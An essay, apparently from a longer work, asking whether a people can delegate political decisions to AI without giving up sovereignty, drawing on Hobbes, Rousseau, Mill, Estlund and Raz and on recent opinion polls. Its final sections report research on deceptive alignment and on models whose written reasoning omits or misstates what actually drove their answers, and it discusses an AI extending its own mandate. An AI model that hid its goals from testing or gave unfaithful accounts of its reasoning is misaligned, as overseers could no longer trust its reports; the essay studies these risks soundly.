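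On an ordinary day, all four rulers have the same power. They collect the same taxes and give the same orders. They differ in whether the people kept a right to meet again and a way of meeting that didn't depend on the ruler.

A parliament that delegates the carbon price normally continues to sit, like the monarch who stays awake. But if the statute allowed a review only after the AI system had certified that emissions were on course, parliament would be in the position of the monarch who can't wake without permission, even though the clause might look like a sensible technical precaution.

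### Lending power without lending will

Hobbes believed that a people could validly give its sovereignty away, and that monarchies began this way. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied this in *The Social Contract* (1762), writing that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". He explains the difference with the example of walking, which requires both the will to go somewhere and legs that work. In a state, the people supply the will by making laws, and the government supplies the legs by carrying them out. The people give officials the job of governing, and can limit it, change it or take it back whenever they like.

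The people cannot, however, delegate their will. By the "general will" Rousseau means what the people want as a body, for their common good. A ruler may want the same thing today, but nothing guarantees that he will want it tomorrow, and any lasting agreement would be luck. The people can say that they want what he wants now, but they can't sensibly say that they will want whatever he wants next year. In Rousseau's view, a people that simply promises to obey has stopped being a people.

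An advocate of AI could reply that agreement need not depend on luck, because engineers could train a system to predict what citizens want, compare its predictions with real votes and correct its errors. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a related idea, in which each citizen has a personal AI agent that reflects their preferences and could vote on their behalf.

This reply weakens Rousseau's argument but doesn't defeat it. Engineers can check the predictions only while citizens continue to vote for themselves. Even a correct prediction that someone would consent is not consent. A bank that knows a customer would accept a loan still can't sign the contract for her.

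Rousseau allows a ruler's orders to count as the people's will, but only if the people are free to oppose them and don't. So a carbon price that no voter has ever considered can still be the voters' own policy, as long as they had a way to object.

Rousseau wants the people to assemble on dates fixed by law, without waiting for a summons, and wants nobody to be able to cancel or postpone the meeting. His cautionary example is the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates whom the people elected for a year and kept on for a second, and who then tried to stay in power by forbidding the assemblies. He expects every government to try something similar sooner or later, and then to treat the silence it has imposed as support. A fixed date can't prevent this, but a government that blocks the assembly must then break the law openly.

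Each assembly would begin by voting separately on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it. Separate votes would also suit an AI mandate. Voters might want software to set the carbon price but distrust the company that supplies it, and a single question would not let them express both opinions.

Rousseau's argument is awkward to use only against AI, because on his view a parliament has no more right than an AI system to make law on its own. He held that elected deputies can't represent the people's will, that a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person, and that the English were free only during elections.

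### A people that mostly sleeps

Tuck finds a less demanding theory in Rousseau. On his reading, Rousseau wanted the people to vote only on fundamental laws and to leave everything else, including decisions about war, to a government, preferably an aristocratic one. In 1764 Rousseau told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to govern constantly as the ancients had. In 1772 he applied the same distinction between fundamental laws and government to Poland, which was too large for its citizens to gather in one place.

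Tuck traces this idea to Hobbes's sleeping monarch. In the book's *Preface*, he compares a democracy to a king who appoints a vizier and goes to bed. The people could decide who should rule and on what general terms, and take no part in ordinary government. Many modern states work roughly like this, with a referendum to ratify the constitution and elected assemblies to pass other laws. Voting matters more than discussion in this kind of democracy. Rousseau thought citizens would decide best if they had good information and didn't communicate with one another, because communication would lead to factions.

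This theory does not require the vizier to be human. If a people can leave ordinary government to a few nobles and remain sovereign, they can presumably leave it to software on the same terms. But Rousseau also warned the Genevans that wanting to be completely free of public business meant wanting to stop being free.

The political theorist Sandra Field doubts that a sleeping people could stay in charge. In *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, Field (2020) points out that the sleeping sovereign is absent from *Leviathan*, Hobbes's later and more famous book, and argues that he had good reason to drop it. By then he had come to see power as something people acquire through their everyday dealings with one another. Officials get used to obeying whoever pays, promotes and instructs them, and a people that appears once in many years does none of this. Field concludes that a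 sleeping sovereign would be either powerless or a cause of conflict, because when it finally gives an order, officials may ignore it, or some may obey the people while others obey the government.

Another critic, Martin Loughlin, reviewing Tuck's book in the London Review of Books, asks how the people's will survives while they sleep, and whether such a system is really an aristocracy in disguise. He contrasts Tuck's image of a sleeping sovereign with the political theorist Nadia Urbinati's claim that representative democracy keeps the sovereign in "perpetual motion" because governments must constantly respond to public opinion.

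The legal scholar Sanford Levinson (2017), in *Wrestling with Popular Sovereignty*, thinks the American people are in a "coma" at the national level. They can't hold a national referendum or recall a president, although many state constitutions allow such votes. He compares a sleeping sovereign to the founder of a family firm, whose portrait hangs on the wall but who will not return to object.

A people also needs somewhere to work out what it wants. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that AI systems controlled by a few large companies already make this harder, partly by moving public debate onto private platforms.

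Tuck and Field could both be correct, because Tuck describes what gives a people the right to rule and Field describes what it needs to enforce that right. Hobbes's sleeping monarch can rule again when he wakes only if his servants still obey him.

### A vote every ten years

In a hypothetical country with no parliament, an AI system sets all taxes, the pension age and the rest of public policy, and the people vote on its mandate every ten years. The constitution fixes the date of each vote, and the people can rewrite the mandate or end it.

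On Tuck's theory, these people are sovereign, like Hobbes's monarch who sleeps for a while and then wakes. They choose the aims of government directly, which voters in most democracies rarely do, and their delegate can't prevent the next vote.

Field's argument supports the opposite conclusion. By the end of a ten-year mandate, every official has spent a decade taking instructions from the system, and every company has spent it lobbying the people who run the system. Most of the figures on the system's performance come from the system itself. No politician has held an office that would make them known as an alternative. If the people vote to end the mandate, nobody is ready to govern, and the officials who must carry out the decision work for the system that was voted out. Rousseau thought that the stronger a government was, the more often the people should assemble, and few governments would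 be stronger than this one. A citizen who turns 18 just after a vote would also be nearly 28 before she had any say.

Even a fair vote on such a broad mandate would give the people little control over particular policies. Suppose five voters each judge the system on three decisions and vote to renew its mandate if they agree with at least two.

| Voter | Reservoir | Carbon price | Pension age | Vote on the mandate |
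|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | Renew |
| B | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Renew |
| C | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Renew |
| D | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | End |
| E | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | End |
| Result | 3–2 against | 3–2 against | 3–2 against | 3–2 to renew |

The AI system keeps its mandate even though a majority opposes each of its decisions. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and it can also happen to a party at a general election. But a party has rivals who can promise to reverse its unpopular policies, and a government can lose a single vote in parliament without losing office. The AI system in this country faces no such rivals or votes. Voting separately on each mandate would remove the paradox.

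The people in this example are sovereign in law but have very little control in practice. They would have much more control if the AI system set only the carbon price, in a country that still had a parliament, rival parties and a free press. Voters could complain to their representatives, newspapers could publish the complaints, and parliament could repeal the statute within weeks. The vote every ten years would then be an extra safeguard. How often the people vote on the delegate therefore matters less than what they can do between votes.

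### Four conditions

Bodin, Hobbes and Rousseau disagreed about much else, but a people that wants to delegate without alienating its sovereignty can take four conditions from them:

1. The people, or representatives whom they can remove, set the ends.
2. The mandate has limits and a term.
3. The power to recall the delegate does not depend on the delegate.
4. The delegate cannot extend its own mandate.

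Rousseau thought the people had to set the ends of policy themselves. The reservoir and carbon price bills can meet this condition if parliament itself decides who gains and who loses, but a pension bill that specifies only a "fair and affordable" pension age does not.

A fixed term makes the delegate a borrower in Bodin's sense, but it also matters what happens when the term ends. A distracted parliament gets its power back if the mandate lapses unless renewed, but loses control without noticing if the mandate continues by default. Lapsing is the better rule for the carbon price, which could stay at its last level until parliament acts. It would be dangerous at the dam, where someone has to operate the gates every hour, so the reservoir statute should name the engineers who take over.

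The recall power must not depend on a certificate from the system, its supplier's consent or evidence available only from either of them. Ministers should not hold the power alone, because they may like having a system to blame. Loughlin makes a similar complaint about Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. He denies that it was a moment of sovereign decision, because the government chose when to call it and did so to manage divisions in the governing party. Citizens could have their own way to start a recall. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures collected within 100 days force a referendum on a new federal law.

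Newfoundland gave up self-government in 1934 without such a route. The dominion was close to bankruptcy in 1933, and a British royal commission recommended a rest from party politics. The legislature held no referendum before asking Britain to suspend the constitution, and from 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners ruled the island. Britain promised to restore self-government when Newfoundland could support itself again and its people asked for it. The island's finances recovered early in the Second World War, but its people no longer had an elected legislature to make the request. They didn't vote on their future until 1948, when they chose to join Canada.

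An AI system could extend its mandate in ways that a human ruler could not. Hobbes observed that a ruler who receives power without a time limit also receives the right to name his successor. An agency that lets the current model train, test and select its replacement gives the model something close to that right, even if the statute has no provision on succession. The mandate can also grow in scope. A carbon-pricing system might work better if it also set fuel duty, and its operators might then let it do so without asking parliament. The minister and parliamentary committee who approve each new version should therefore also approve each new task. The system should have no part in setting the date of the recall vote, wording the question or counting the votes.

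Meeting these conditions secures the people's right to take the power back, but does not guarantee that they would still have the staff and skills to use that right.

### Can a majority waive the conditions?

Suppose 60 per cent of voters approve a constitutional amendment that gives an AI system permanent control of the pension age, with no provision for recall. They have heard the objections and still prefer the system to politicians.

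There is a serious case for respecting their decision. Democracy is supposed to let the people decide, and their most important decision is how to govern themselves. Anyone who overrules them claims to know their interests better than they do, which is the usual complaint against technocrats. Rousseau himself writes that a people can always change its laws, even good ones, and asks who could have the right to stop it from harming itself. Hobbes would also accept the result, since he thought a majority could transfer all the people's power to a king.

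John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reply to this kind of argument, although he was writing about individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defends people's freedom to make their own choices, including bad ones, but makes an exception for a person who sells himself into slavery. Others should respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, which this choice ends. Mill concludes that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Likewise, a majority's decisions deserve respect because the people should govern themselves, and that reason can't support a decision that stops them from doing so.

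The comparison isn't exact, because a slave loses control of his whole life, while this electorate would lose control of only one policy. But Mill also doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should leave a person no freedom at all to withdraw. The pension age is partly about money, but it also determines how many years people must work.

Some liberals reject Mill's exception. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that people who are sovereign over their own lives may give up even their freedom. But he thought a state could refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it could seldom be sure they were voluntary. The same doubt applies to many votes to give up power. In December 1851, less than three weeks after Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's coup, French voters agreed by about 7.4 million votes to 640,000 to let him write a new constitution. Parts of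 the country were under martial law, and many of his opponents were in prison.

Even a completely free vote is harder to justify than Mill's case, because the man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, while the 60 per cent also give up the freedom of the other 40. Rousseau asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority rule itself depends on an earlier agreement that everyone accepted. Losing a vote is normally tolerable because the losers can try again, and few people would agree to a system in which losing once could mean they never vote again.

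Later voters have an even stronger complaint, since they never had a vote on the delegation. Rousseau argues that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. He says an absolute government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be absolute. The French constitution of 1793 declared that one generation can't subject future generations to its laws.

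Later generations always inherit decisions they didn't make, such as those behind past emissions, but they can usually change the policy. The amendment would prevent them from changing the pension age, however badly the system set it. Voters who were happy with the system's choices wouldn't need the amendment, because they could renew its mandate.

This also answers the objection that a ban on permanent delegation would itself limit what the people can decide. A majority that wants an AI system to set the pension age for a hundred years can renew the delegation each term. The ban only stops it from deciding for the next majority. A policy can still be made hard to reverse without being irreversible if, as supporters of the amendment might say, pensions need a firmer commitment.

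### What people tell pollsters

Several recent surveys have asked whether people would let AI make political decisions, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In autumn 2025, Rasmussen Reports polled 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The poll asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power from "most human lawmakers" and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions (The Washington Times, 2025). Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports that 41 per cent were in favour, 49 per cent were against and 10 per cent were unsure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 35 per cent strongly against and 21 per cent strongly in favour. Thirty-six per cent of respondents would let an AI system determine people's rights.

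Support was higher in Russia, which is not a democracy. Gazeta.Ru reported in May 2026 that, in a survey of economically active people by the recruitment site SuperJob, 55 per cent favoured replacing officials with AI and 54 per cent favoured replacing some members of parliament with algorithms that analyse data about voters. Support for replacing officials was higher among Russians aged 45 and over (63 per cent) than among those under 35 (50 per cent), whereas in the American poll voters under 30 were keener than those in their thirties. One Russian supporter wrote that AI would at least be honest. An opponent expected new officials with access to the AI's settings to take the place of the old ones.

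The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that studies public views of AI, asked separately whether AI could make better decisions and whether people wanted it to decide, which most pollsters treat as one question. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 36.6 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions. About half wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another person to decide for them, so their objection was not only to machines. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under.

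The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were mostly young and comfortable online, so the figures don't represent any country's population. Belief in AI's superior judgment is also hard to measure precisely. For earlier rounds, *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38 per cent when AI was compared with government representatives, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58 per cent when it was compared with local elected representatives.

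Other American surveys found little support for handing serious decisions to AI. YouGov (2026) found that 23 per cent of adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about decisions that affect individuals, such as hiring, loans and parole. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision.

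Support for letting AI make policy decisions shows no clear sign of rising steadily. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) had already reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. Nobody has asked the same people the same question since, so the newer, higher figures may reflect different wording. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo where people could actually vote for an AI mayor, support fell in later elections, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

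Even a large and stable majority in the polls would show only that people accept rule by AI, not that it is legitimate. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a government's legitimacy from people's belief that it is legitimate. Polls measure the belief, which may be mistaken. Governments also work to produce this belief, and Engel notes that AI can help them by tailoring their messages to each citizen.

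People may also accept a procedure only because they like its results. Engel and two colleagues tested this in an experiment where participants earned money, paid tax on it and could buy more influence over which organisation received the tax. Participants paid more for arrangements that gave them more influence. But most also expected the others to follow their own preferences when choosing an organisation, so the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should run the country may similarly be imagining an AI that agrees with her.

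Answering a poll is not consent. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, judge the use of AI in government by three kinds of consent: explicit (an actual agreement), tacit (shown by conduct) and hypothetical (what people would agree to under fair conditions). Poll respondents know that nothing will follow from their answers, so they haven't agreed to anything, and their answers may change when they see a real bill.

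Public opinion matters to a parliament that is thinking of delegating. If 90 per cent of adults said they would be happy for an AI system to set the pension age, parliament would have a good reason to debate a bill. But the system would have no authority until the bill became law, and it would lose that authority when its mandate expired, even if it was still as popular.

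## Whether better judgment gives an AI the right to decide

Many participants in the Global Dialogues survey believe that AI could make better decisions than elected representatives. If they are right, it may seem to follow that AI should decide, just as a patient who knows nothing about surgery should leave the operation to a surgeon. Plato argued in this way for rule by philosophers, and political theorists call rule by those who know most "epistocracy". With very little change, the same argument can be made for rule by AI.

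### The argument from superior knowledge

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, reconstructs the argument in order to refute it. It has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who makes them or how.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions these are.
3. Knowing better gives those few a right to rule the rest.

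Danaher's version of the argument replaces the few with algorithms. He borrows a point from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, that the few need not be wiser in general and may know better about only one kind of decision, or only for a while. There could therefore be a case for giving a carbon-pricing system authority over the carbon price even if it had no information about schools or defence.

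Someone who thinks politics is only a clash of preferences will reject the first premise. Estlund objects that if no decision is better than any other, a civil rights campaigner is confused to believe that segregation was unjust even where a legislature had properly voted for it. Some democrats value elections only for their fairness, since every voter has the same chance of affecting the result. Estlund replies that tossing a coin also gives all voters the same chance, which is zero, and is much cheaper. Anyone who objects to government by coin toss must think that voters' opinions have some tendency to produce good decisions.

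The lack of an agreed test for a good pension age doesn't refute the premise either, because people who can't agree whether it should be 66 or 68 may all see that 85 would be wrong.

The second premise is only that some people know more than others about what a government should do. Most people assume this when they call a politician incompetent. The premise is compatible with human equality, because people's claim to equal respect doesn't depend on having equally good political judgment.

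For an AI system, supporters have to establish the second premise question by question, and so far they have no way to do this for the pension age. Estlund also assumes that people who know more are about as well-meaning as everyone else, so their extra knowledge does good. We can't take this for granted with software. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points to research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during testing but pursues different goals in use. Extra knowledge could enable such a system to do more harm.

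### Being right and being in charge

Estlund grants the first two premises but rejects the third. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon's skill is a good reason to choose her, but she may operate only because the patient has agreed.

Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund proposes that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A point of view doesn't qualify if, for example, it depends on the belief that one race should rule the others. But a mistaken point of view can still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope did know God's will, this would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

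Any claim that a particular group knows best will fail this test, because sensible people can dispute it. The same problem arises with AI. Suppose one company's model recommends a pension age of 66, a rival's recommends 69, and both companies publish impressive test results. A voter could reasonably trust neither model, because she may suspect that the tests measured something other than good pension policy, or that each company wants the contract.

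Estlund argues that epistocracy has more to justify than democracy, even though sensible people also dispute whether voters choose well. Epistocracy makes some people formally and permanently subject to others, whereas the losers of one majority vote may win the next. He also sets democracy a fairly low standard of accuracy, comparing it with a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convict whom he privately believes innocent, even if he is right. The verdict binds him because every qualified point of view can see that a jury trial is much better than chance at finding the guilty, even if more accurate procedures exist. Likewise, an AI system would not acquire parliament's authority by outperforming it.

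This argument doesn't exclude every machine. If a reservoir system had handled fifty years of recorded storms and then ten years of real ones better than any engineer, a householder below the dam would struggle to find a sensible reason to doubt it. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an arrangement, the arrangement can have authority as though people had consented. The reservoir system might gain authority this way, because a householder might be wrong to refuse releases that kept her neighbours' homes dry.

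Estlund never gives a full list of the qualified points of view, which is the weak point of his theory. If the list is long, hardly any government could satisfy all of them, and if it is short, epistocracy might. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the requirement does not even rule out plural voting, which gives better-informed citizens extra votes. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement, but considers universal suffrage a greater injustice. In his view, citizens have a right to be ruled competently by competent people.

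A right to competence only sets a minimum, so an advocate of AI cannot extend Brennan's argument to show that citizens have a right to the most competent decider available. A patient, for example, is entitled to a competent surgeon but may still turn down the best one in the country.

Estlund's conclusion also has support that doesn't depend on his list. In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that an expert's authority serves to make up for other people's unreliability, so obeying the expert is justified only if it doesn't expose people to much the same problems again. A voter who can't judge climate economics may be equally bad at judging which AI system is good at it, so if she has to pick one to obey, her choice may be just as unreliable.

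Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that anyone has to choose between knowledge and democracy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already tends to put able people in charge, in a way that avoids Estlund's objections. An AI system that a parliament chooses, supervises and can dismiss could avoid them too. Its authority would come from a statute, as the surgeon's comes from the patient's agreement, and its superior judgment would be parliament's reason for passing that statute.

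### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives good judgment a much larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) applies this idea to public decisions. He separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A reliable flood forecast has theoretical authority. An AI system has practical authority over a householder only if she is likely to act better on her own reasons by treating its orders as binding than by deciding for herself. Raz calls this condition the normal justification thesis.

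The theory also requires that the orders rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and that people let the orders replace their own judgment rather than weigh the two together. Arithmetic supports the second requirement, even though it sounds servile. Suppose a householder who must decide whether to leave home in a storm is right 70 per cent of the time, and the system is right 90 per cent of the time. If she obeys only when she agrees, she always acts on her own judgment and is still right only 70 per cent of the time. To benefit from the system's greater accuracy, she has to obey it even when she thinks it is wrong.

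Raz's test could also favour an AI system on the carbon price. A driver may accept that she should do her share to cut emissions but not know how much driving that allows. A well-chosen price spares her the calculation. The test rules out a system that serves somebody else's reasons, however capable it is. A patient's reasons for wanting an operation don't include the revenue of the company that reviews her request, which is why paying reviewers a share of the savings from refused care is troubling.

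Authority of this kind varies from person to person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggests that someone who has lived beside a river all his life may not be subject to the government's authority on how to conserve it, because he knows more than the officials do. By the same reasoning, the reservoir system might have authority over a family who moved to the town last year but not over a retired dam engineer. Law can't easily make such exceptions, and even the engineer has a reason to comply when safety depends on everyone following the same plan.

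The test doesn't require people to understand how an authority reasons. They can go by its record, but Rost points out that they must be able to judge that record for themselves. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz's theory implicitly requires people to reliably believe that an authority meets his conditions. If it does, Raz and Estlund are closer than they seem, because a system whose superiority nobody can recognise would have no authority on either view. If it doesn't, an AI could have authority over people who have good grounds to doubt it. There is no record to judge on the pension age, so whether an AI could have authority there depends largely on which reading of Raz is right.

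Raz's critics think he makes authority too easy to acquire. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate, and that it cannot deny legitimacy to an expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds the dictator objection stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may decide, since he does set some. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain why they bind people. A citizen who thinks a new tax is foolish may feel obliged to pay it because her side had a fair chance to defeat it, a reason she would not have if a dictator had set the same tax.

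These objections apply directly to an AI that took power on the basis of its record. They are weaker when a parliament has delegated a particular decision to the AI, because voters can still replace the parliament.

### When deciding matters more than deciding well

Raz himself sets a limit, which Kirby calls the independence condition. A better judge has no authority over matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. For example, software that chose spouses more successfully than people do would still have no right to decide whom anyone marries.

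Raz's condition is about individuals, and it isn't obvious that a whole people also has matters it should decide for itself. A single voter has little say over the pension age now, since she has one vote among millions and may have voted for the losing party. If an AI system took over the decision, she would lose very little personal control.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar imagines a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and, by luck, does very well. Another man makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar judges the second man more self-determining and thinks the same is true of communities, so a country that followed good policies without knowing why they were good would be less self-governing than one that had worked them out.

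That loss is trivial for some decisions. Hardly anyone would feel less free because software had chosen the right setting for a sluice gate. But deciding how long people should work also means deciding what the young owe the old, and many citizens form a view on that only by arguing about it. If an AI settled the question for them, even well, those citizens would not form a view of their own.

The condition still requires weighing the quality of a decision against the value of having elected representatives make it. If every parliament for thirty years had avoided the question and the pension fund was nearly empty, the quality of the decision might matter more. A severe enough crisis could therefore outweigh this reason for keeping pensions in elected hands, so it doesn't justify a permanent ban on delegating them to AI. It also leaves elected representatives free to take advice from AI.

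### Decisions that nobody can follow

Even a parliament with every right to delegate might choose a system whose decisions nobody can understand. Danaher thinks this threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the philosophy behind it, but Danaher sets out his argument explicitly.

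Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. Traditional warehouses keep similar items together, such as books with books. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is shelf space, and workers depend on it to find anything. They know the system's purpose and can see that it saves space, but they couldn't run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that government could gradually come to depend on AI in the same way as it adopts one useful system after another.

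He demands that people know more than a system's purpose. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and challenge the factors an audit program uses to pick likely evaders, although they don't need every technical detail. Trade secrets make this difficult, and so do programs that learn their own rules from data. Governments also build new software on top of old, so even someone who understood each program might not understand what they do together.

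Danaher nevertheless doubts that people should simply resist. Algorithms help understaffed tax offices to catch evaders, and may be less biased than officials if their designers take care. He is just as doubtful about the ways of keeping the systems while restoring public understanding:

- If experts review the algorithms, they may find them incomprehensible. If they succeed, everyone else has to trust the experts, which is epistocracy again.
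- Drugs or implants that improve human thinking would help people keep up with one another, but not with programs that compare billions of data points.
- Citizens could record and monitor officials, but recordings don't explain an algorithm.
- Each citizen could have a personal AI assistant. Somebody else would have to build it, though, and citizens might end up deferring to it. In teams of people and chess programs, top players can be a handicap because they overrule the program too often.

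Danaher's best hope is a combination of legal review and human enhancement, but he isn't optimistic. The personal assistant he discussed sounded futuristic when he wrote. Anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule, but his objections still hold. A citizen who asks one company's model to explain another's gets a second opinion, but she still has to take it on trust.

Danaher's standard may be too strict, since few citizens could explain how a central bank forecasts inflation. He admits that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise that they should overcome if they can. Lazar's publicity requirement is more attainable. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that those in power have the right to use that power and are using it properly.

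Lazar defends it with the example of a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random. A computer notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up litter she didn't drop. The stranger is a constable, but neither of them can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

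The requirement has practical limits. Officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so they needn't write one for each decision as long as they could produce it on demand. They can explain decisions involving military secrets to elected representatives in private. But they must be able to show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare claimants thousands of automated debt notices, shows why officials should have to disclose this information. A class action revealed that the software averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

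Citizens also need the right kind of reasons. If a court fined a woman for speeding because she drove a sports car and sports car drivers often speed, it would wrong her even if she had been speeding, because its evidence would be about other people rather than what she did. Machine-learning systems tend to work in this way, by comparing each case with similar past cases. That is a serious objection to using them alone to apply rules to individuals, but a much weaker one to using them to make policy. A carbon price applies to everyone, and it should rest on statistics about how drivers in general respond. But citizens still need to see the reasons for the price, because no existing rule settles what it should be.

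### Whether opacity is really the problem

Some people would accept an opaque system if it worked, just as most patients would prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The better citizens can check a system's results, the less they need to follow its reasoning. The reservoir is much like medicine, since floods are easy to count and nobody at the dam gains from one. A pension system is very different, because no trial can verify that a retirement age is fair and the treasury gains whenever the age rises.

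Another reply is that human officials are opaque too. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choices. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some explained their choice by features of the face they had rejected. A minister's account of why she chose a pension age of 67 may be no more reliable.

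Lazar answers that public explanations don't depend on knowing what officials privately thought, because minutes, evidence and draft orders show how a ministry reached a decision. He accepts that algorithms could meet the same demands. The comparison with people therefore lowers the standard for an AI system but doesn't remove it. A ministry that uses software should be able to show at least as much about how it reached a decision as it could when people did the work.

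Perhaps the public needs a good justification but doesn't need to see the whole process. A government that published its system's code and all its data would overwhelm most readers, and some would suspect that the real code was elsewhere. Officials who deliberate in public may also avoid asking basic questions for fear of looking stupid, though such questions are useful when the subject is a complicated model. On this view, ministers should explain which goals they chose and how they ranked them, and the system should give reasons for its results in ordinary language. For example, a borrower would learn that the bank refused her loan because people with so little collateral often default, and would know where to appeal.

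This is good advice, but its usual defence is that justifications make people more willing to accept decisions, and accepting a decision doesn't make it legitimate. Lazar adds that a justification shows only that a decision was reasonable, not how the government reached it or whether anyone had the right to make it. A government could also reach a decision for bad reasons and then publish better ones.

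Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and is not wrong in itself. For instance, a secretive minister may be breaking a duty to account for her decisions. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics need a different explanation of what is wrong with rule by algorithm.

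Volkov may be right about a state in which an algorithm governs by itself. Delegation, however, always involves a principal. A carbon-pricing system can't owe anyone an explanation, but the parliament that empowered it and the ministry that runs it can. If they choose a system whose prices can't be explained, they breach their duty to explain. Volkov's argument is therefore useful mainly for showing that complaints should go to the parliament and the ministry.

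### When a model writes out its reasons

If the reasons in a language model's written explanation were the ones that produced its decision, much of the objection that its decisions are opaque would disappear.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation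 isn't necessarily candid.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a test without hints. The researchers asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of inconsistency on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on only 0.04 per cent. Yet the same Claude model had usually failed to mention the hints, so a ministry can't rely on a single test of faithfulness. Newer models also need their own tests.

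An AI's explanation can justify its answer without describing how it reached that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the sum while another found its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which gives the right answer but wasn't the method it had used.

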